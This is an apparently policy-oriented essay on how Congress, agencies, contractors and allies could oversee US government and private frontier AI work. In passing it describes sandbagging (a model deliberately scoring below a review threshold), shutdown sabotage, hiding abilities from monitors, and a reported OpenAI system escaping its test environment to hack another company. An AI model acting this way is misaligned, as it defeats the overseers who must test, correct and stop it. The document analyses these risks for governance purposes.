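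Twenty-four organizations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed memorandums with the U.S. Department of Energy in December 2025 that mostly commit them to further talks. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes a framework for sharing information that leaves the terms of each project to later agreements. Anthropic announced that it "seeks to" provide its Claude models and a team of engineers. Neither announcement covers who would own a jointly developed model or who would pay if it caused harm. The terms may also vary between companies, since the start-up Radical AI negotiated changes to its memorandum, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils 24 AI research partners in Genesis Mission push*. By June 2026, the department's public list of partners no longer included Anthropic, and the department gave no reason there.

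The terms for funded projects are much more specific. The Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) are templates for the teams that win Genesis awards. Signed agreements may differ, but in July Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract* (2026) adopted similar terms on data, foreign access and termination.

Under the templates, each party owns what it develops alone. Teams often fine-tune a model, which means training an existing one further on specialized data. The developer can then own the new weights, the parties can own them jointly, or the laboratory can own the architecture and training code while the company owns the task-specific weights.

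None of these choices gives the government the original model. If a laboratory fine-tunes a company's general model to design fusion reactors, it can use the new weights only under the license for the original, even if it owns them. The company can revoke that license, and the laboratory needs another agreement to keep using the original after the project ends.

Cheap access could deepen this dependence. In *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026), OpenAI promised $4 million in access to its Codex coding tool for about 2,000 researchers, and up to $10 million in model use for $2.5 million spent. A laboratory that built its methods around those prices would find it expensive to switch suppliers. OpenAI also offered specialized biology and cybersecurity capabilities to "selected" researchers and early access to some models to "trusted" laboratory leaders. Restricting such capabilities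 makes sense, but a supplier that controls access can influence which public scientists test its strongest models.

For now the department has several suppliers, including Google, Microsoft and xAI. An AGI project that merged the leading laboratories, as Aschenbrenner expects, would leave it with only one.

Companies may mark data and models from a project as protected, typically for five years, and the government then cannot share them freely outside its own agencies and contractors. Trade secrets that a company developed earlier with its own money are protected without a time limit. These protections mostly keep information from independent scientists and the public, because the department's inspector general and the head of GAO have "unrestricted access" to records pertinent to the funded work. However, a company could argue that records of how it trained its original model are not pertinent,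 even though an inspector would most need those records if the training had accidentally rewarded deception.

The company must cover the government's costs if someone sues over the project, unless government employees were at fault. The templates for work with a laboratory also rule out claims for indirect losses. These terms protect the Treasury from ordinary lawsuits, but the protection is limited by what the company can pay. A start-up could not compensate the victims of an epidemic that its model helped someone cause.

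### If an engineer finds a dangerous capability

An engineer at a biotechnology company that works with a national laboratory under these terms might fine-tune a model to design vaccines, then find in a test that it can also redesign a virus to evade them. The engineer would tell a manager, who would have to decide whether to tell the government.

The Department of Energy's templates list incidents that a company must report as soon as possible, including a death, an injury requiring hospital treatment, a serious breach of an environmental permit, more than $50,000 of damage to government equipment, and anything likely to attract heavy media coverage. The list does not include the discovery of a dangerous ability in a model, though the manager might still have to report it if it would delay the project or prompt questions from the public. The company might also have to report it as an accomplishment,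 since the templates require prompt notice of "significant target accomplishments".

A safety review might not catch the problem either. On projects with proprietary data, the company and the laboratory must test a model for dangerous uses, such as designing pathogens, before they release it or let outsiders use it. They do this testing themselves, and they can use the model internally without it. The template for open projects requires no such test, even though it commits the parties to publishing the model's weights. Each side has 30 days to object to a publication, but the other side only has to consider the objection.

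Several people could stop the work, though most of them would have a reason to hesitate or would need someone to tell them first:

- **The company** could pause, but under one of the two funding templates it gets paid only when it reaches a milestone, and the department may cancel the agreement if it misses a deadline.
- **The laboratory's operator** could halt the company's work on site if the company had broken safety or security rules. Discovering a dangerous ability might not break any.
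- **The department's technical representative** might understand the danger best but could not order a pause, because the company may ignore technical advice that changes the project's cost or schedule.
- **The agreements officer** could end the project without giving a cause, but only with 30 days' notice. A vague article on "temporary intervention in unusual circumstances" might allow something faster.

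The department has more power over the laboratory itself. The Department of Energy's contract for Jefferson Lab in Virginia, for example, includes a standard federal clause that lets the contracting officer suspend work for 90 days. At Los Alamos in 2023, a widespread breakdown in the cleanup contractor's training program led to a stop-work order, which delayed waste disposal by about three months. In the vaccine case, an order to the laboratory would not necessarily stop the company from running the model on its own computers.

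If the manager did nothing, the engineer could go to the inspector general or Congress. The templates forbid confidentiality agreements that would prevent this, but legal protection for such reports has the limits Hastings-Woodhouse describes.

An AGI contract could close most of these gaps in a page or two. It could list the abilities that a contractor must report within a few hours and name an official with the authority to suspend work immediately, including on the company's own computers. It would also have to cover internal use.

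### Contractors as a check on the government

Contractors have some advantages over a purely federal project. IFP notes that private companies lead in applying AI to research and often have more computing power, talent and money than federal science does. Contractors can also pay more than the civil service, which would help a project that had to compete with AI companies for engineers. Without contractors, the government might have full control of a model but not know how to make it safe.

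Employing staff through a contractor also distances them from political orders. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can fire most agency heads at will, but an engineer at Fermilab works for the contractor. An administration that wanted the engineer gone would have to pressure the contractor, for example by threatening its fee or contract renewal. That might well succeed, but it would take longer than a direct dismissal and involve more people who could object or leak.

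US law requires the directors of the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia nuclear weapons laboratories, who work for contractors rather than the government, to assess each year whether the country's nuclear weapons are safe and reliable. The energy secretary must pass their reports unchanged to the president, who must send them to Congress. A similar law could require the technical director of an AGI project to report every few months on whether the staff could still control their models. That would give lawmakers a judgment that the project's political leaders had not edited, though the director's employer would still want to keep the contract.

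Contractors can also refuse to take part. Under the Genesis templates, either side may leave on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. The effect of a refusal depends mainly on who owns the model. The operator of a government laboratory could delay the work by quitting but could not stop it, because the government would keep the computers and any weights it owned, and most of the staff would probably stay on under the next operator.

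A company that owned the model could withdraw its license if the contract allowed it and the government did not invoke the Defense Production Act. Anthropic could set limits on military use of Claude partly because it owned Claude. A supplier can therefore refuse effectively only under the same terms that make the state dependent on it.

This check is uncomfortable because voters do not choose a company's executives, who might use the same leverage to demand more money or to block a policy they disliked. A president with several suppliers could also turn to a more obliging one, so a refusal would work best when the state depended on a single company, which good procurement officials try to avoid.

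## Classified review of private models: Executive Order 14409 and the Super Intelligence Force

A company that owns its model can turn down a government contract, but it may still need the government's goodwill to release the model. In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration held up or interrupted releases by both Anthropic and OpenAI without owning a share in either. Much of the process is classified or unpublished, so it is a useful test of how far Congress, courts and independent experts can check secret decisions about AI.

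### What the order sets up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, after Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April raised fears of AI-assisted hacking. Much of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), concerns defending government computers, but Section 3 deals with private models.

Executive Order 14409 directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, to develop a classified benchmark, or set of tests, for a model's skill at cyber operations. They must also set a threshold score. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models exceed the threshold, and those become "covered frontier models".

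The same agencies must design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The public may have to wait longer than the partners for access.

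The order does not require permission to start a training run or to use a model inside the company that built it. A developer could spend six months using a covered model to help build its successor, and offer the original model for review only when it was ready to sell. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testing a nearly finished product gives more realistic results, but officials learn of a dangerous model later. The benchmark covers only cyber skills, so the ability to design a pathogen or deceive testers would not put a model over the threshold.

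The White House finished the framework by its August deadline but declined to publish it. People briefed on it told Axios that it defines a covered model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining those capabilities or risks. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During a review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it. Those logs could be valuable to an investigator who was allowed to read them.

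The reviewers may also be short of staff. CISA has shrunk from 3,400 employees to 2,200, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's civilian testing center, has only 20 to 30 full-time employees, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?*.

### The NSA director's two roles

The NSA director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it. A policy memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* objects that no qualified outsider would catch mistakes. The NSA might label a harmless model as covered and delay it needlessly, or miss a dangerous one. Developers could not check whether the agency treated them equally.

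The memo proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, run the tests. These centers already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and they do not depend on AI companies for money. They would report that a model exceeded the threshold, that it did not, or that it could not be classified, and the NSA director would still make the final decision. The memo estimates the first-year cost at $30 million to $75 million, which is far less than the cost of a frontier model.

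The existing arrangement has some strengths. Three agencies write the benchmark, the director must consult several others, and the NSA probably knows more about breaking into computers than any civilian agency. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that a government benchmark able to detect dangerous capabilities is a stronger basis for a future mandatory system than Biden's order was.

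But the NSA also appears to be a customer, given its reported use of Mythos, which the Cairo Review essay describes. A presidential memorandum of June 5 directs officials to make the best models widely available to national security staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An agency that wanted to exploit the flaws a model had found would have a reason to delay giving the model to the people who would fix them. There is no public evidence that the NSA has done this, though there probably wouldn't be any even if it had.

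### How voluntary is the review?

The review is formally voluntary. Section 3(c) bars reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of AI models. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI who was no longer in government, reportedly secured the voluntary approach and the 30-day limit, while others pushed for a mandatory system (Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026)).

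Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them for 19 days. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the department cited the protection of "emerging and foundational technologies" and a disagreement over a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards).

OpenAI was due to launch GPT-5.6 during that time. At the government's request, it began with a limited preview for partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

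*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these events made the framework "voluntary" in name only. OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic, and every developer now has to consider the same threat. Critics on the right have made the same complaint. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors.

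Conner cannot show that OpenAI would otherwise have refused, and he accepts that another administration might also have restricted Mythos. The export controls also rest on a different law, so a company that declined a review would not be breaking any rule. But a company deciding whether to decline would still have to consider everything the government could do to it under other laws, and the wording of section 3(c) would not help it much.

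A formal licensing system might protect companies better, because it would normally have published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that the order does not specify when the 30 days start, what would justify an extension, or what happens when they end. She proposes that companies should be free to release a model at the end of the period unless officials invoke a specific legal power and give their reasons in writing.

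Secret access lists could also be abused. Conner gives the hypothetical example of a president who, before an election, treats the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner but not the Democratic National Committee. No published rule would prevent this.

### The reasons for secrecy

The case for classifying the benchmark is fairly strong. Hickok (2026) criticizes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* but acknowledges that if a foreign intelligence service knew exactly what the NSA tested for, it could work out which attacks the United States was able to detect. Developers also have trade secrets to protect, and the order requires confidentiality when officials handle their models.

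This does not explain why the framework itself is secret, since the order does not classify it. A White House official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" material just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The White House did not respond when Semafor asked for its reasons. According to Lawfare, the Wall Street Journal reported a week after the order that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies put the order into effect. CAISI is still testing models.

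De Mooy notes that export rules have long combined secret methods with public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key or the speed of a processor. Without revealing the test questions, the government could similarly publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review, along with yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided.

The public does not currently know where the threshold lies, which models exceed it or who the trusted partners are. De Mooy says that roughly 100 organizations have access and that nobody has published the criteria for choosing them. The industry is uncertain too. In September, more than a month after the White House finished the framework, people familiar with it were still asking how to approach the government and who would review the models (Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*,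 2026).

### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) puts the number of companies at six. The companies agreed to four layers of controls on frontier models, including internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards, according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

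Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution in a way", according to Political Wire's *Trump Announces Vague ‘Morally Binding’ AI Deal* (2026). Unlike a constitution, which can be enforced against the people who govern, the accord is a voluntary pledge by companies. Basu (2026) summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

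Five days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in a social media post. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

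The Associated Press report mentions no law or executive order as the Force's legal basis. A president can ask officials to work together without one, but the request gives them no new legal powers. The Force therefore has to rely on its members' existing powers, which are considerable. Ferguson's commission can investigate companies and sue them for deceiving consumers, Michael influences what the Pentagon buys, and Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss Ferguson at will, so the commission is no longer an independent member of the group.

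The Force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, ending around February 12, 2027. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the members also asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on three kinds of risk. One is "model control and accountability", which goes well beyond the cyber skills in the June order.

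The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael is to build a system for companies to give the government early warning of hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the accord. The Force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders then warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

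The Force has no announced duty to report to Congress or the public, and its charter does not appear to be public. The Federal Advisory Committee Act, which generally requires open meetings and records, exempts groups made up entirely of federal officials. The Act applies to the science council because it includes outside members, with exceptions for classified matters. The public may therefore learn more about the Force's work from the council's report than from the Force itself.

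### Who can inspect classified AI work?

The order does not require any report to Congress, but a separate law requires intelligence agencies to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities. The NSA could argue that testing an American company's product is not an intelligence activity, but refusing to brief the committees that authorize its budget would be unwise.

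Members of these committees can learn much that they cannot tell the public. In 2011, Senator Ron Wyden told the Senate that Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" to learn how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, but he could not say what the interpretation was. The public found out in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents showing that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in Congress, but those who reveal secrets there could lose their committee seats and their access to classified information. The committees can also vote to publish classified material, though they rarely do. Members can express some dissent in the committees' ordinary public reports. For example, the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year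 2027* (2026) includes additional and minority views.

Inspectors general can read classified records and often publish shortened versions of their findings. The NSA and the Pentagon each have one, and the special inspector general that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would do similar work for an AGI project. The secretary of defense can cite national security to stop an investigation by the Pentagon's inspector general, but must tell Congress. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires.

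An intelligence employee worried about the reviews could take an urgent complaint to the intelligence community's inspector general, but the inspector general would pass it to the director of national intelligence, who now also chairs the Super Intelligence Force. The director must forward such complaints to the intelligence committees within seven days. In 2019, an acting director withheld a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine for several weeks after that deadline.

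Cleared evaluators would be better able to notice a technical mistake. But under the Federation of American Scientists' plan, the research centers would send classified reports to the agencies that sponsor them, so they could correct the NSA but could not tell the public about the mistake. The GAO works for Congress and has cleared staff, but Hickok complains that the order gives it no role, and intelligence agencies have often resisted its audits.

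Courts can examine secret evidence in private, but someone has to bring a case first. The order creates no right that a company could enforce in court, and the 2018 export control law exempts decisions made under it from most of the usual judicial review of agencies. The government can also invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold evidence, which sometimes ends a case. Anthropic has been able to go to court over the Pentagon's attempt to label it a "supply chain risk" because that was an official decision. A company that delayed a model after a private phone call would have much less to challenge. Journalists face a similar obstacle because the Freedom of Information Act exempts properly classified records.

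### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House national security lawyer, argues that AI makes this kind of oversight harder than it was for earlier secret programs. In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Deeks describes AI systems as one black box, because even their developers cannot fully explain their decisions, and classified national security work as another. When an agency uses AI in classified work, overseers struggle to tell whether officials are acting lawfully and competently.

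The two kinds of secrecy compound each other because each undermines the usual remedy for the other. Thousands of researchers, customers and journalists can test an opaque commercial model, but classification prevents this. Congress oversees a classified program by having a few cleared people question the officials in charge, which is of limited use if the officials do not understand the system either. For example, if a model deliberately did badly on the NSA's benchmark and scored just below the threshold, the director might honestly tell the Senate committee that the model was not covered. The senators would have no reason to doubt it, and no outside laboratory could repeat the test.

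One reply is that AI is easier to examine than people. An inspector can give a model the same task a thousand times, change one detail and see what happens, which is impossible with an intelligence officer. Logs can also record every instruction. This is a good argument for giving inspectors access to the model as well as the paperwork, but it assumes they have the skill and computing power to test it, and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in normal use.

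Another reply is that a few well-qualified insiders may be enough. The government has kept nuclear weapons designs secret for decades while separate laboratories checked each other's work. The research centers in the Federation's plan could similarly check each other's work on AI. Deeks's argument does not rule this out, and she looks to several kinds of insider, including government lawyers, as well as to Congress, technology companies and allied governments. But rival experts can act as a check only if they can disagree safely and someone with power hears their objections.

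The reviews under Executive Order 14409 are also a mild case of the problem, because the developer knows its model better than the NSA does and can publish its own test results. A state project would have no independent developer to do that.

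## What Congress could require, fund or end

Lawmakers who wanted to see a state project's test results would have to require them by law. Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) proposed something close to this in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), introduced on September 29, 2025. The bill covers private developers, but one clause would have officials develop options for the government to take over their work.

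### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

The bill gives the secretary of energy 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Anyone developing a model with more than 10^26 FLOP would have to take part and hand over whatever the program needed, including the code, the training data and the weights. In classified tests, skilled attackers would try to break each model's safeguards. The program would use these tests to estimate how likely the model was to escape control or deceive its operators. A developer that refused to cooperate could not deploy its model and would owe at least $1 million a day.

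The tests have no pass mark, so a company that cooperated fully could release its model immediately, even after a terrible report. The bill also defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer, so the ban would not affect internal use. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) nevertheless calls the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" because of the fines, and notes that the bill provides no new funding.

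Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight and update it at least once a year. The plan would have to cover the test results, possible licensing rules, ways to monitor AI hardware, and whether the tested models could exceed human oversight. The Genesis Mission's yearly report has to cover much less.

The program must also develop options for managing superintelligence if it seems likely to arise, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". The clause orders a study but does not authorize a takeover. The study might begin fairly early, because the bill's definition of superintelligence includes AI that only matches people in most areas, if it can also work autonomously and might modify itself in ways that escape human control. Many writers would call that AGI. The choice of department is also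 awkward, because the Harrises thought the Department of Energy was the most likely owner of a national project. The energy secretary could therefore be advising Congress on whether to enlarge the secretary's own department.

*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a supportive analysis, argues that the Act's program would give the government the "situational awareness" it needs to keep up with AI. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. That is a long time in this field. In December 2019, OpenAI's best public model was GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent page.

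The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee. In September 2026, the two sponsors pressed congressional leaders for a vote after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly about existential risks (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before the November election, and Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world "a HOAX". S. 2938 and the 2026 bills have the same deadline as the GENESIS Act, January 3, 2027.

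### Who could order a halt

Some of the 2026 bills would let an official suspend a model. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), championed by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would allow the secretary of commerce to suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. The model would have to present an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The company could ask for a hearing within ten days, but the secretary would decide the outcome. A final order would last 90 days and be renewable. The company could not go to the federal district court in Washington until the secretary issued a final order, unless it had a constitutional claim. The secretary would have to send every order to four congressional committees within three days.

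The FRONTIER Act would also make these orders the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, "including the President", may restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A president might get around this limit by giving a different reason, and a court would then have to decide whether that reason was the real one.

Under the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, the secretary of homeland security would issue the order after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. The grounds include a model that sabotages its own shutdown, hides its abilities from its monitors, or unintentionally causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The secretary would have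 to report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report.

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill on July 23, days after news that an OpenAI system had broken out of its testing environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face (Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The bill might not have covered that incident. It excludes events during structured testing, although a court might decide that a test stops being structured once the model escapes. One of the models involved was also unreleased, and the bill applies to companies that offer the technology to outsiders.

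Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of an unsafe model and let the company challenge the decision in federal court. They had published no text by mid-September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the bill might let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions.

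Senator Mark Warner's bill, S. 5061, would give the government advance notice but no power to stop a release. Developers would have to give the NSA their model weights at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. If the NSA found a danger, its director could only offer guidance to "inform voluntary vendor actions", according to a law firm's analysis, *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*.

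The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go furthest. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. It would also pause advanced AI development until the department had rules in place, and the department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a board of experts to advise the department but names no court or other body to review the department's orders. The ban would include AGI because it covers AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks.

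Most of these powers would probably not apply to a government project. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government". The Kill Switch Act applies only to entities that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill regulates any "person" who develops a large model. Courts usually read "person" as excluding the federal government, although the bill might still cover a contractor. Even if the bills did apply, it would be up to a cabinet secretary to halt the president's own project.

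### Authorization, money and expiry dates

Congress has more direct control over a project it pays for. An authorization law creates a program and sets its terms, so lawmakers would use one to establish a board, require safety cases or forbid training runs above a certain size. But the money comes from separate appropriations laws, and Congress spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on programs whose authorizations have expired. An administration can also start a program without a new authorization, as happened with the Genesis Mission. An authorization law therefore restrains a project mainly through what it prohibits.

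Congress can end almost any program by denying it money in the yearly appropriation, but the appropriation is often late. When Congress misses the October 1 deadline, it usually passes a stopgap law that continues existing programs at the previous year's rate and bars new ones. A project that had already started would continue under the stopgap, and multiyear contracts would make it more expensive to cancel.

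Congress can also attach conditions to funding. In 2002 the Pentagon was developing Total Information Awareness, a system for searching personal records for signs of terrorism. In February 2003 Congress barred further spending on it after 90 days unless the Pentagon delivered a detailed report, and barred its use against Americans without a specific new law. The Pentagon delivered the report in May, and in September Congress ended the program's funding. However, a classified annex allowed some of the tools to continue for foreign intelligence, and journalists later reported that the NSA had taken over part of the work. An AGI project's leaders could avoid a funding condition in the same way unless it also covered classified budgets and successor programs.

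A sunset clause requires the president to get Congress's agreement to continue a program, so either chamber can end the program by declining to renew it. In March 2020 Congress let several Patriot Act surveillance powers expire, although investigators could keep using them in cases already under way. A similar exception in an AGI law would let the project keep using its existing models indefinitely. The law would also have to specify who keeps the model weights if the program ends.

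Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI's dangers. If lawmakers could not agree on one, the ban would continue.

### Why a committee could not have a veto

Under *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress cannot use the simplest check, a clause forbidding a training run until, say, the Senate Armed Services Committee approves it. Immigration officials had let Jagdish Chadha stay in the country after he overstayed a student visa. The House overruled them under a law that gave either chamber a veto. The Supreme Court held that Congress can change the legal rights and duties of people outside the legislature only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. A committee has even less claim to a veto than a whole chamber. A court would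 probably strike out only the approval clause, so the project could train without the committee's approval.

Congressional committees have kept some informal vetoes. After President Reagan objected to a committee veto in 1984, NASA's administrator promised the appropriations committees that the agency would still ask them before exceeding certain spending limits. NASA needed their goodwill for the next budget. An AGI project might make a similar promise, but it would not be legally binding.

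Congress could lawfully impose a waiting period. The president must usually notify Congress 30 days before a large arms sale, which gives lawmakers time to pass a resolution against it. But the president can veto the resolution, and Congress has never blocked a sale this way. In 2019 the Trump administration declared an emergency to skip the wait for sales to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan. Congress passed three resolutions against some of the sales, and Trump vetoed all three. The notice still has some value, because administrations often delay or change a sale when senior lawmakers object.

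A rule that required Congress's approval would be much stronger. The law could forbid any training run above a set size until Congress enacted a joint resolution allowing it. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has a rule of this kind for changing its computing threshold. Such a rule complies with *Chadha* because both chambers and the president take part, yet a majority in either chamber could block a run by voting no. But Congress is slow even when its members agree, so the law would need to guarantee a prompt vote.

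Releasing money in stages could have a similar effect. Congress could pay for training first, then either vote later on whether to pay for internal use or release that money once an official certified the safety tests. The official would have to be in the executive branch, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress cannot give executive decisions to someone it can remove, in that case the head of the GAO. The president might then be able to dismiss an official who refused to certify.

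### A model trained between two reports

Suppose an AGI project must report to Congress every January 31. It starts training a model on April 3, 2028, finishes training on June 9, completes its tests on June 30, and begins using the model for AI research on July 3. The next report is due almost seven months later, and the project's authorization doesn't expire until September 30, 2032. By the time Congress receives the report, the model may have helped build its successor.

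| Instrument | Date | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 45-day wait before training | Notice by February 18, 2028 | Gives Congress time to object, but the president could veto a law against the run |
| Approval by joint resolution | Before April 3, 2028 | Prevents the run unless both chambers agree |
| Notice within three days of starting | April 6, 2028 | Informs Congress nine weeks before training ends, but stops nothing |
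| Money for internal use held back | Before July 3, 2028 | Prevents internal use until Congress votes or an official certifies the tests |
| 21-day wait after testing | June 30 to July 21, 2028 | Delays internal use by 18 days |
| Next yearly appropriation | October 1, 2028 | Could end the work after 90 days of internal use |
| Yearly report | January 31, 2029 | Records what has already happened |
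| Sunset | September 30, 2032 | Ends the project more than four years later |

How much time the waiting periods give Congress would also depend on its calendar. In autumn 2026 the House planned a six-week recess, so a project that gave 45 days' notice on the first day of the recess would have left members three days to act after they returned. The law on nuclear cooperation agreements does not count long adjournments toward its waiting period, and an AGI law could do the same.

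Withholding money would be less reliable than it looks in the table. By July the project would already have the chips and electricity it had used for training, so running the model might cost little extra, and companies could donate more computing power. The law should therefore also forbid internal use until the condition is met.

A rule based on the size of a training run also needs to define what counts toward that size, because engineers could otherwise stay below the limit by improving an old model in several smaller runs. The FRONTIER Act prevents this by adding the computing power used for later modifications to that of the original run.

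## Votes and board seats in the "Intelsat for AGI" plan

If allied governments owned part of an AGI project, their votes could restrain an American president, as Congress could. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes rules for such a project, including each group's share of the votes, and drafts a treaty in plain English. He calls the project "Intelsat for AGI", after the satellite organization.

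MacAskill expects many details of the proposal to be wrong and has no current plans to develop it further. He has become more hesitant about it since he first wrote it, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives may lead companies to solve more of the safety problem. He still gives specifics because a sudden change in political mood could lead governments to set up a project in a hurry, and they would then need a design.

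He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do, at any level of expertise, and more cheaply than they can.

### Nine founders and their shares

The project would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, supply essential parts of the chip industry.

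Members would own equity in the project, which would entitle them to a share of the profits and, if they were countries, to votes. For every 100 points of equity:

- the United States would hold 52;
- the other eight founders would hold 15 between them;
- countries "in good standing" would receive 10;
- other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 in stages.

Companies and individuals would get profits but no votes. A country would be in good standing if it had not attacked the members or tried to train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP without the project's permission. Half of the 10 reserved points would be divided equally among countries in good standing, and the other half would be divided among them by population. India would receive about one point and Jamaica about 0.03.

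A board of governors would run the project, with a seat for every country that had contributed more than 1 percent of the investment. It is unclear whether all eight smaller founders would qualify, because MacAskill does not divide their 15 percentage points among them. With equal shares, each would have almost 1.9 points and a seat. If they divided the points in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would have about 0.2 and the Netherlands about 0.9. Neither would then have a seat, even though the Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. The original Intelsat let small members combine their shares to qualify for a joint seat, and a similar rule would help here.

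### What the United States could decide alone

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them with its own 52 points. MacAskill chose this because he thinks that the United States would not join on worse terms and that one country can decide faster than nine.

Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The draft treaty's list of them includes:

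- which company develops the AI;
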